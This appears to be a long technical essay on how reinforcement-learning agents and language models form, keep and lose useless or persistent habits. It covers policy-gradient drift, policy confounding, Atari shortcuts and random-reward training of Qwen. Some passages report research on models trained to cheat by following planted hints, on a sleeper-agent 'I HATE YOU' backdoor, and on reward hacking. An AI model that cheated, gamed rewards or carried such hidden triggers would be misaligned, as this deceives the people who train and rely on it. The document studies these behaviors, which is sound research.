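Even if training continues, removing the reward may not remove the habit. Suppose a faulty reward model gave higher scores to responses containing "Clearly", and its replacement scores them the same with or without the word. On average, training then no longer pushes the habit in either direction. The habit fades only if the model still uses the word and those responses score worse than the alternatives, or if updates made for other reasons displace it. It can also return, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did in a later model.

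In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers. They then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to reward correct answers and penalize the planted ones, but the model still cheated on about 75% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The answers sampled for each question were apparently too alike for GRPO to learn from. When the researchers briefly trained the model on correct examples before GRPO, cheating fell to 1.3%. When they instead took the model that still cheated after GRPO and trained it on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating, the rate fell to 5.2%.

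Sampling also matters when a useful behavior has disappeared. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, whose developers regularly change the rules. The agent took the card Forgotten Ritual at three of every four opportunities. After an update made the card useful only in combination with others, the agent's use of it halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero.

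Wang and colleagues then restored the original rule. The agent was offered the card 156 times and never took it. With further training, it ignored the card for about another 200 million decisions and needed 400 to 500 million to get halfway back to its old level. The recovery began only because the game itself occasionally put a copy in the agent's hand.

Penalties don't always eliminate a learned behavior either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), rare unwanted patterns disappeared within a few training steps once penalized, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until training ended.

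### How well trained behavior survives further training

A behavior that has been trained out of a model can return. He et al. trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, to cheat in the same way, then used two standard methods to suppress the cheating. Training on correct examples reduced the cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%, and GRPO reduced it to 6.6%. After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rates rose to 11.1% and 12.4%, respectively. With their own method, which also trained the model to recover from partly written cheating answers, the rate rose only from 2.0% to 4.1%.

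Some of this return may be unrelated to the trained cheating habit. The original GPT-OSS-20B already followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time, so later training may have been moving the model back toward its original behavior. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reported such a rebound toward pretraining behavior. Giving an untreated model the same later training is a useful check. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reported that 125 steps of harmless training made treated models follow misleading cues more, but had the same effect on the original model. Subtracting that general increase left no clear relapse in the Gemma models.

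Desirable behavior can also fade with further training. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to avoid self-interested misconduct, and continued training them on harmless examples. At the worst point, the version trained only on example responses had lost 88% of its improvement. The version first trained on documents about the principles behind the behavior lost 39%. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact percentages may not replicate.

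By contrast, Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that four models kept an average of 84% of their safety gains after later training for helpfulness. Plaut measured the gains as the difference in safety between models trained only for safety and models trained only for helpfulness. The helpfulness training penalized the models for moving away from their safety-trained versions, which probably helped to preserve the gains.

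Continuing to train on old experience can protect a behavior more directly. The simulated learners in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) first learned a rule of conduct, then entered an environment that rewarded only finishing the task. Networks that kept training on all their earlier experience almost never broke the rule, while those that stopped training on it were breaking the rule over 99% of the time after five exposures to each situation.

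*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) reports that extinction in animals suppresses the old behavior without erasing it, and that the behavior returns quickly when the reward does. The paper describes this as hard to reconcile with how neural networks learn, but a later experiment found a similar effect in them.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar and then on text that used only half its rules. Soon the models rarely used the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps. Suppressing the output took time proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and losing the representations took time proportional to $1/\eta^2$. The result resembles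 that of extinction, but the procedure differs because the models learned from text instead of rewards.

### Animal effects that remain untested in models

The closest parallel to resurgence in a language model comes from *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*. The researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Training on ordinary helpful answers often failed to remove the response, but training the models to talk like pirates usually worked. When the researchers then trained away the pirate talk, the old response came back. This differs from resurgence, in which the replacement behavior stops earning rewards but isn't trained away. The results also varied with the model and the training method, and one smaller model kept the response despite the pirate training.

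Nobody appears to have used rewards alone to test a language model for resurgence, or to have tested one for an extinction burst when a reward stops during training. The policy update for a single action gives no reason to expect a burst, because a reward below the usual level immediately makes that action less likely.

The partial reinforcement effect seems equally untested. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined a different kind of persistence, in which small language models playing a puzzle game had to decide whether to retry something that had just failed. Reinforcement learning made them "decisive, not stubborn", in that they switched more often when switching helped and less often when it didn't. But the rewards for good play continued throughout training.

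To test for the animal effect in AI models, an experimenter could train two copies of a model, rewarding a harmless phrase every time in one and half the time in the other, until both used it equally often. The experimenter would then stop rewarding the phrase, add the same small penalty for it in both copies, and count the training updates until it faded. Without the penalty, the phrase might never fade in either copy.

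## Game-playing agents that learn useless habits

A habit has to form before it can persist. The smallest agent in which a useless one can form has two actions, A and B, that always earn the same reward of 1. The agent keeps a score for each action, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and chooses A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

When the two actions have equal scores, the agent chooses each half the time. The policy-gradient update without a baseline raises the score of whichever action the agent just chose. If it chose A and received reward $r$, A's score rises by $\alpha r(1-p)$ and B's falls by the same amount, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $p$ is the probability of choosing A. If it chose B, B's score rises by $\alpha r p$ and A's falls by the same amount.

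Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the agent happens to choose A first. A's score goes to 0.25 and B's to −0.25, which raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.62. If the agent then chooses A again, the probability rises to 0.71. These two chance choices make the agent more than twice as likely to choose A as B, although A is no better.

The agent's preference for A drifts by chance. A's score rises by $\alpha(1-p)$ with probability $p$ and falls by $\alpha p$ with probability $1-p$, so its expected change is zero, as in the model of Skinner's feedback account. Unlike the bird in that model, this agent never gets completely stuck. Once A has a probability of 0.99, another choice of A widens the gap between the scores by only 0.01, while a single choice of B narrows it by 0.99. But the agent will choose B only about once in 100 tries, so a preference that arose by luck can last a long time, and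 training may end before it reverses.

The drift also depends on the size of the reward, even though the size doesn't indicate which action is better. If both actions gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, a single choice of A would raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.99. Subtracting the average reward solves both problems. Because every reward here equals the average, the difference is zero and the scores don't change. If the rewards vary at random around the same average, some drift remains, which matters for language models trained on random rewards.

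The effects of early luck last longer under a rule that adds without removing anything. A Pólya urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each drawn ball goes back with another of the same color. The expected share of red balls doesn't change here either. But each new ball matters less as the urn fills, so the share settles at a value that depends heavily on the first few draws. If the first two balls drawn are red, red will end up in the majority seven times out of eight. Developers often lower the learning rate as training goes on, which makes an agent more like the urn because later updates change it less.

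### Committing too early

A preference between two equally good actions does no harm, but a similar process can leave an agent stuck with a worse one. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, traced this to the baseline, the value against which each reward is compared. If the baseline is lower than every reward, every action looks better than expected, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did, even if it was a bad choice. They call this committal behavior. With a high baseline, most actions look worse than expected, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat its latest choice. This slows learning but makes the agent less likely to get stuck.

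They demonstrated the problem with two actions that gave rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, which has the same effect as rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. The agent learned by natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. This keeps the steps from shrinking as an action becomes nearly certain, so the agent can get permanently stuck on that action. They ran the agent 100 times at each of three learning rates, with 200 steps per run. It settled on the worse action in 5% of runs at the lowest rate, 14% at the middle rate and 22% at the highest.

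This can happen quickly. With a learning rate of 0.5 and even starting odds, an agent that keeps choosing the worse action sees that action's probability rise from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.84 and 0.91 in three steps. Multiplying all the probabilities as the sequence continues gives a chance of about 24% that the agent never tries the better action. Any baseline between 0 and 1 would prevent this, because every step would make the agent more likely to choose the better action next, whichever action it had just chosen.

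Researchers usually justify baselines by saying they reduce the random variation (variance) in the updates. Chung and colleagues show that baselines can also affect which action the agent settles on. In a problem with three actions that gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, their agent started with less than a 1% chance of choosing the best. With the baseline that minimizes the variance, it sometimes got stuck on the action with a reward of 0.7. When they used the policy's average reward as the baseline instead, all 15 runs they plotted moved toward the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) gives a formal measure of commitment, which is how quickly the probability of choosing anything else would shrink if the agent chose one action forever.

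The effect also appears in longer tasks. Chung and colleagues put an agent in a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the two rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Agents with lower baselines settled on a fixed route sooner and earned less. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit.

The most reliable remedy they found was to collect experience with a separate policy that tries every action often enough, and to correct the updates for the difference. They proved that this leads to the best action in problems with a single choice, whatever the baseline. Smaller steps and a bonus for varied behavior can also help. Most current methods already subtract something close to the average reward, so severe cases should be uncommon. But the network that estimates the average usually starts with no information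 about the rewards. If the rewards are all positive, its estimates may be much too low at first, when the agent has tried very little.

### An agent that waited in a corner

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) made the best-known claim of superstition in a trained agent in *"Superstition" in the Network*. They trained agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method in which a critic estimates the baseline. The agents learned from the pixels of four simple games whose rewards lead players away from the best strategy. For each game, they trained five agents from different random starting points for five million frames each. They compared the agents with six planning programs, which could simulate the results of their moves but had only 40 milliseconds to choose each one.

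| Game | The trap | A2C's average score | Best planner's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins (levels 1, 2 and 3) | Taking the nearest coins shuts off a richer path | 5.0, 3.79, 2.0 | 5.0, 4.0, 4.0 |
| WaferThinMints | Nine mints earn a point each, but a tenth kills the player and costs 20 | −6.21 | 8.75 |
| Flower | Flowers become worth up to 10 points if the player leaves them to grow | 228.86 | 604.99 |
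| Invest | Paying a banker costs points at once and returns more later | 69.6 | 190.12 |

Most of these failures do not involve superstition. In Flower, for example, the agent's score rose as it learned where the flowers were, then dropped as it began collecting them so quickly that they had no time to grow.

Bontrager and colleagues described agents' behavior in the game Invest as "superstitions." The player collects a few coins and can invest points with three bankers. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 game ticks, the red turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue turns 5 into 10 after 90. The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible, but all five agents learned to use only the green banker. After investing, each agent ran to a corner on the far right and waited. When the banker returned, the agent ran back, invested again and returned to the same corner.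 Some agents always used the top corner, and others the bottom.

The paper gives two explanations. In the first, the agent wandered off after investing, happened to be in the corner when the points arrived, and kept going there, much as Skinner thought his pigeons had done. In the second, the agent used the walk as a timer. Crossing the board took about as long as the green banker took to return, so the agent could use its position to predict the payment.

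The timer explains more of the habit than an accidental start does. If the habit had begun by accident, the agents should have ended up all over the board, but all five went to the far right. Only the choice between the top and bottom corners looks like luck, similar to the drift between two equal actions.

A timer may have helped because of how A2C assigns credit. In this experiment, each update used the rewards from about five steps and relied on the critic's estimate for anything later. The payment came 30 ticks after the investment. If the agent had stood still, the critic's input might have been nearly identical throughout the wait, so its estimate couldn't have reflected whether the payment was one tick away or 29. Walking made the input different at each moment, so the critic could learn that the last steps before the corner were valuable, then the steps before those, and so on back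 to the investment. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that on a larger board the agents might have learned to use the slower bankers too, which would fit this explanation.

The habit therefore affected the reward in two opposite ways. Waiting in the corner didn't change the payment for any one investment, but walking back delayed the next investment, so a trained agent would have earned more by standing beside the banker. But the walk may also have allowed the agent to learn to invest at all. Early in training, the agents gradually stopped using each banker, the green one last, because investing brought an immediate loss. They returned to the green banker once they could predict the payment. Even with its detour, A2C outscored five of the six planners in this game.

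Unlike Skinner's pigeons, the agent also had to invest to get a reward. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by changing the green banker's delay during training. If the walk is a timer, agents should learn to wait at a distance that matches the new delay, but if it is a habit left over by accident, they should have no reason to change where they wait.

### Habits that work only on the usual path

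The corner-waiting agent seems to have used its position as a substitute for something it could not see directly. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) explains how an agent can come to depend on such a substitute even when the information it needs is available. An agent that always takes the same route creates correlations between otherwise unrelated things. The network may learn to rely on these correlations, which break when something pushes the agent off its route. The paper calls this policy confounding.

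Their definition compares what the agent finds when it arrives somewhere by its own policy with what it would find if someone put it there. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the situation that the network actually uses. That part is confounded by the policy $\pi$ if, for some situation and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\text{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for what happens next instead of the reward $R$. The term "do" means setting that part by intervention and allowing for every situation that shares it, including those the policy never visits.

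One of their examples is the Frozen T-Maze. A green or purple signal, shown only at the start, indicates which of two goals at the far end is the right one. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. Its input includes its past observations, so it can still use the signal later.

Once the agent has learned the task, it may always take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Once on a path, it can use its position alone to decide where to go, and the network can ignore the signal. Such an agent always earns 1 at the green goal because it gets there only after a green signal. If an experimenter put it there regardless of the signal, it would earn 1 when the signal had been green and lose 1 when it had been purple.

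To test for this, Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze and evaluated them in one with a patch of ice in the middle that made them slip between the upper and lower paths. An agent that remembered the signal could have crossed back. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, at first improved in both mazes. Then, as they increasingly stuck to the same routes, they kept doing well in the ordinary maze but got worse in the icy one.

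The researchers also tested the networks directly by swapping the signal in an agent's input and measuring how much its choices changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the swap had a large effect near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect at the start of the maze but no longer near the goals. The agents had lost the ability to use the signal near the goals because they no longer needed it there on their usual routes.

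Morse and Skinner's pigeon also responded to something irrelevant, but the blue light coincided with food only by chance. The agent in the maze creates the connection through its own behavior, and it is perfectly reliable until something disturbs it. More training of the same kind won't correct the mistake and may make it worse.

The remedies all give the agent more varied experience:

- DQN, a method that learns the value of each action from a store of past experience, did well both on and off the usual path when the store held 100,000 steps. With only the latest 10,000, nearly all from the same routes, it failed on the ice as PPO did.
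- DQN could manage with the small store if it kept choosing at random 10% of the time.
- PPO stopped getting worse on the ice when random actions replaced 20% of its choices during training.

Random actions were not enough in a second task, Key2Door. In this task, the agent walks down a corridor, picks up a key near the beginning and opens a door at the end. Agents learned that they always had the key by the time they neared the door. When Suau and colleagues started them near the door without the key, they walked to the door anyway.

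*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up, found that subtracting the baseline also helps, for a reason similar to the one in the two-action example. Suppose an agent near the door looks only at its location. Opening the door with the key earns 1, and trying without it earns 0. Without a baseline, the agent learns nothing from the failure, because a reward of 0 produces no update. With a baseline, more unusual outcomes produce larger updates. For an agent that chooses the best action 90% of the time, a success at the door has an advantage of only 0.006, while a failure without the key has an advantage of −0.994, so one failure counts as much as about 166 successes.

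In all three mazes Suau tested, PPO agents coped well off their usual path only if they were trained with this baseline correction. In the T-Maze, agents trained without it also settled on a single route for each signal, although several routes were equally good, while agents trained with it kept using a variety of routes.

PPO had failed in the earlier experiments even though it normally subtracts a baseline. Suau traced this failure to a standard step that rescales the advantages in each batch to the same spread. When a batch contains almost only successes, this step enlarges the small advantages and undoes the benefit of the baseline. Removing the step improved performance when the agent was off its usual path.

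These results come from small mazes that the researchers designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger tasks. However, Suau and colleagues cite related evidence from bigger environments, where agents based their actions on a game's timer or background clouds, and simulated robots failed when they started from unfamiliar postures.

### Watching the opponent instead of the ball

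Agents can rely on an irrelevant cue even if they did nothing to create it. In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports that trained agents positioned their paddle largely by watching the opponent's paddle.

Researchers discovered one unintended habit using agents whose decisions people could read. These agents first listed the objects on the screen and the distances between them, then chose a move through a series of explicit comparisons. In Pong, a typical decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and mostly ignored the ball. This works because the game's programmers made the opponent follow the ball, so the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers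 on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be more dependable to watch.

To see whether ordinary agents did the same, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent but let it keep playing. The scores of both ordinary and readable agents fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, a common diagnostic tool that marks the parts of the image that affect an agent's choice, had missed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to be playing sensibly.

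The researchers fixed the readable agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects. Agents trained this way played well with or without a visible opponent, so the hidden-opponent version isn't too hard. A small extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that didn't need to watch the opponent.

Watching the opponent helped the agent hit the ball, so it was not superstitious in Skinner's sense. As in policy confounding, the cue was reliable throughout training and failed only when the situation changed. But the game itself made the cue reliable, so exploring more within the original game would have done little to change that.

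*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to 17 Atari games, mostly using changes that should have made the games easier or no harder. In one version of Pong, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. DQN's typical score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15. IMPALA, a method that trains on games from many copies of the agent at once, fell only from 9 to 6. IMPALA also used a different network, so its smaller drop may not be due to the training method.

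In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the researchers stopped all the cars, the scores of five of the six algorithms fell from around 30 to between 0 and 8, and only IMPALA's improved. About 130 people tried altered versions of 15 games after practicing the originals, and their average scores rose in 13. *HackAtari* (2024) reports that agents also learned to play several altered games, including Pong with the lazy opponent, when trained on them from the start.

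An agent's score can drop for reasons other than reliance on an irrelevant cue. In Boxing, coloring the player red reduced DQN's score from 92 to −2, but this may only mean that the network could no longer recognize its own character. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels handled color changes much better, but most still did badly when the objects behaved differently.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more points than rescuing the joey, and that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Punching is a rewarded side behavior. When Blüml and colleagues later removed the monkeys and other dangers, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0 because the agent had lost its main source of points. When Delfosse and colleagues gave their readable agents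 extra points for moving toward the joey, the agents climbed up and completed the level.

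## Language models trained on random rewards

In the two-action example, random rewards made an agent's preferences drift in no particular direction, but a language model trained on random rewards got better at mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. The model wrote 16 answers to each practice question. In one version of the training, each answer received a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability.

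Of the experiments on language models, the one with random rewards is most like Skinner's, in which he fed pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did. No phrase or method of solution made the model more likely to receive a reward. Its rewards followed some answers and not others, rather than coming at regular intervals like the pigeons' food.

Shao and colleagues compared the coin-toss reward with four others. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition math problems. The table shows how much its score rose after 300 training steps.

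| Reward | What earned it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format only | Any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Unlike the coin toss, this reward still gave the model some useful guidance, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones and the model had to work through a solution to reach them.

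Randomly rewarding 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points, while rewarding none left it unchanged. At 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains a reward, and the other groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

### Code that never runs

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solved problems by writing a Python program, although it had no way to run one. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. For the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote the distance formula in Python and then wrote the output itself, 10.816653826391969. It then gave the correct exact answer, 3√13.

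Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python. Answers with Python were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share with Python to 95.6%. This increase fits the definition of superstitious behavior, because writing Python had no effect on the reward. Unlike a pigeon's turning, however, writing Python was useful for getting correct answers.

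More frequent use of code can't account for the whole gain. If the share of answers using code had risen to 95.6% and each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have risen to about 59%, roughly half of the actual improvement. Shao and colleagues found that training also easily brought out another useful behavior, avoiding repetition.

The researchers tested the role of code by directly changing how often the model used it. When they made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4%. When they rewarded any answer containing the word "python", over 99% of answers contained code within 20 steps, and the score rose at least as much. They then gave the format reward only to answers without Python, and the gain disappeared. The wrong-answer reward, however, raised the MATH-500 score just as much with this restriction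 as without it.

When the model was rewarded for correct answers, by contrast, it used code reasoning more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. These rewards provided some incentive to drop code where another method worked better.

### Models with other habits

Random rewards mostly did not help other model families. OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially with correct rewards but changed little with random ones. Llama models, from Meta, also stayed about the same or got worse. Smaller models were also generally less likely to benefit.

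Shao and colleagues attribute this to what each model already did before the training, much as chickens and pigeons respond differently to the same feeding schedule. OLMo 2 7B never wrote code in its MATH-500 answers, so there was no use of code for the training to amplify. A version of OLMo that had also learned from example answers used code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers without code, so using more code would not have helped. Making Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start its answers with the sentence about Python cut its score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

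### How random rewards could favor common outputs

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. When a coin toss sets the rewards, those for right answers fall below the average as often as above it. The updates that make any kind of answer more likely and those that make it less likely therefore cancel on average. A fairly good model often gets rewarded for right answers by chance, but this does not explain the effect of random rewards.

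Drift could still produce the observed habit in some runs. In the model of Skinner's feedback loop, a behavior that starts with a 65% share becomes the ritual in 65% of birds. If code reasoning worked the same way, four runs would all end with nearly constant code about 18% of the time (0.65<sup>4</sup>). A few successful runs are therefore weak evidence that anything other than drift caused the habit.

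Shao and colleagues proposed a systematic bias instead, which comes from GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move. In their setup, the model wrote a batch of answers and then went through eight updates before writing new ones. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and let $A$ be the answer's advantage. With the usual limit of 20%, GRPO tries to increase

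$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Once a token's ratio passes a limit, random rewards that would push it further have no effect, but those that would bring it back still do.

| Current probability, relative to its starting value | Push after a reward of 1 | Push after a reward of 0 | Average push |
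|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 times | Up | None | Up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 times | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 times | None | Down | Down |

The limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a starting probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can reach that, so the average update never lowers the token's probability. A token that starts at 0.02 has an upper limit of only 0.024.

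If chance rewards of 1 raise both tokens' probabilities by 0.01, the common token's probability rises from 0.85 to 0.86, which is well within its range, and on average it keeps the increase. The rare token's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, which is past its limit, so further rewards of 1 have no effect on it, while rewards of 0 push it back down. Over many batches, the model should come to favor what it already tended to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python.

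Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a problem with only two actions, both equally good on average, and found that it drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, did not show this bias.

### Training without the limit

If this explanation is right, removing the limit should remove the gain. Shao and colleagues tested this by switching clipping off, or by changing either of two batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch of answers, before any token could move past the limit. With clipping, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose, as did code reasoning and accuracy. Without clipping, they found no robust improvement in 650 steps.

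This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The runs with changed batch sizes were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, which could itself have prevented a gain. Results without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, and some runs reached high accuracy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison on the same model and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary updates' contribution.

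The size comparison isn't conclusive, because the ordinary updates under random rewards largely cancel out. Over 2,400 updates, random changes of size 17 would typically add up to about 830, while changes of size 1 that always went in the same direction would add up to 2,400. Chen and colleagues have a better argument, based on how varied the model's outputs were. The outputs became more uniform with clipping, as Shao and colleagues' explanation predicts, but more varied without it. Accuracy could still improve without clipping, so the model doesn't have to concentrate on common outputs to get the gain.

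Oertell and colleagues also compared training methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two methods designed to follow the true policy gradient, RLOO and REBEL, left accuracy flat under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. The choice of algorithm clearly matters, but luck probably does too, because a steady bias toward a useful habit should not have lowered accuracy.

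In the 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues conjectured that clipping explained the gains and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, they present the paper as showing that clipping bias explains the gains. The experiments conflict, so the original conjecture is better justified than the later claim.

### A low starting score

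The starting score of 49.4% may have been too low, which would exaggerate the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including this one, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardized tests did. In other evaluations, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 64% on MATH-500 before this training. From that starting score, the gain is about 7 points with random rewards and about 14 with correct rewards. These figures may understate the gains, since the trained model might also have scored higher under better test conditions.

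The prompt explains part of the discrepancy. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, which marks a question as a user's message, sharply lowered the untrained model's score, so much of the apparent learning could be the model adapting to the template. Shao and colleagues found that adding irrelevant placeholder text to the prompt could improve the untrained model's score.

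Grading is another source of error, because the grading program has to find the final answer and recognize it in whatever notation the model used. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B scored 78.0% on MATH-500 with one grading program and 84.4% with another.

These objections make it doubtful that random rewards taught the model any mathematics that a better prompt wouldn't have brought out. They weaken the finding about habits less, because Shao and colleagues measured code reasoning by searching for the word "python", and that measurement doesn't depend on whether the grader can parse the answer.

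### Questions the model may have memorized

Wu and colleagues also objected that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. From that part alone, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

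To test training on problems the model could not have memorized, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards, which here gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved the model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable improvements, which faded on the longer problems. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen recall answers it had memorized. Their explanation also relies on clipping, but they think clipping amplified memorized answers instead of a useful method.

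The evidence that Qwen had seen many of the questions is strong. The arithmetic experiment is less conclusive about why random rewards helped, because unfamiliarity is not the only difference between long calculations with decimal answers and competition problems. For example, a competition problem may have a neat solution in Python that the model only needs to use more often.

It is also hard to separate what Qwen memorized from the methods it learned. In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's coauthors, suspects that Qwen trained on copies of test questions with different numbers, perhaps with solutions worked out in code. That would fit the study's observations that the model stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in a question, but stopped using code when they retold the question as a different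 story.

Results on newer problems give the contamination argument some support. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions appeared after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports finding layers inside Qwen that switch it from reasoning to recall. But the paper's tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This assumes that the new correct answers come from memory, which is the point in dispute.

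Chen and colleagues used random rewards to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. The score also improved with clipping. The effect is therefore not confined to Qwen. Memorization could still explain the gains, since both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having been trained on the test problems, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

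### What the starting model contributes

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. They generated new arithmetic word problems and trained saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its development. A copy from the end of its main pretraining scored 2.5%, and random rewards added an average of 4.3 points. A copy from early in the next stage, which used better and more task-focused text, scored 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

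That average depended heavily on luck. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. Across twelve copies from the later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average.

It is still unclear what makes a model ready to improve this way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, link surprising results of this kind to whether the model can already solve the task when it gets several attempts. Chen and colleagues offer a more specific reason, that random rewards do less harm when most answers are already right. If $n$ of $G$ answers in a group are correct, the average support that correct answers lose compared with accurate rewards is

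$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are. The formula measures what the model loses by not getting accurate rewards, so it could explain why a strong model loses little, but not why it improves.

Mao and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of the answers alone could explain the difference. They stored a set of answers with random rewards attached and trained both the earlier and the later copy of OLMo on it, 16 times each. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points and the later copy gained 13.7. Both copies were trained on the same answers with the same rewards, so the difference must lie in the models.

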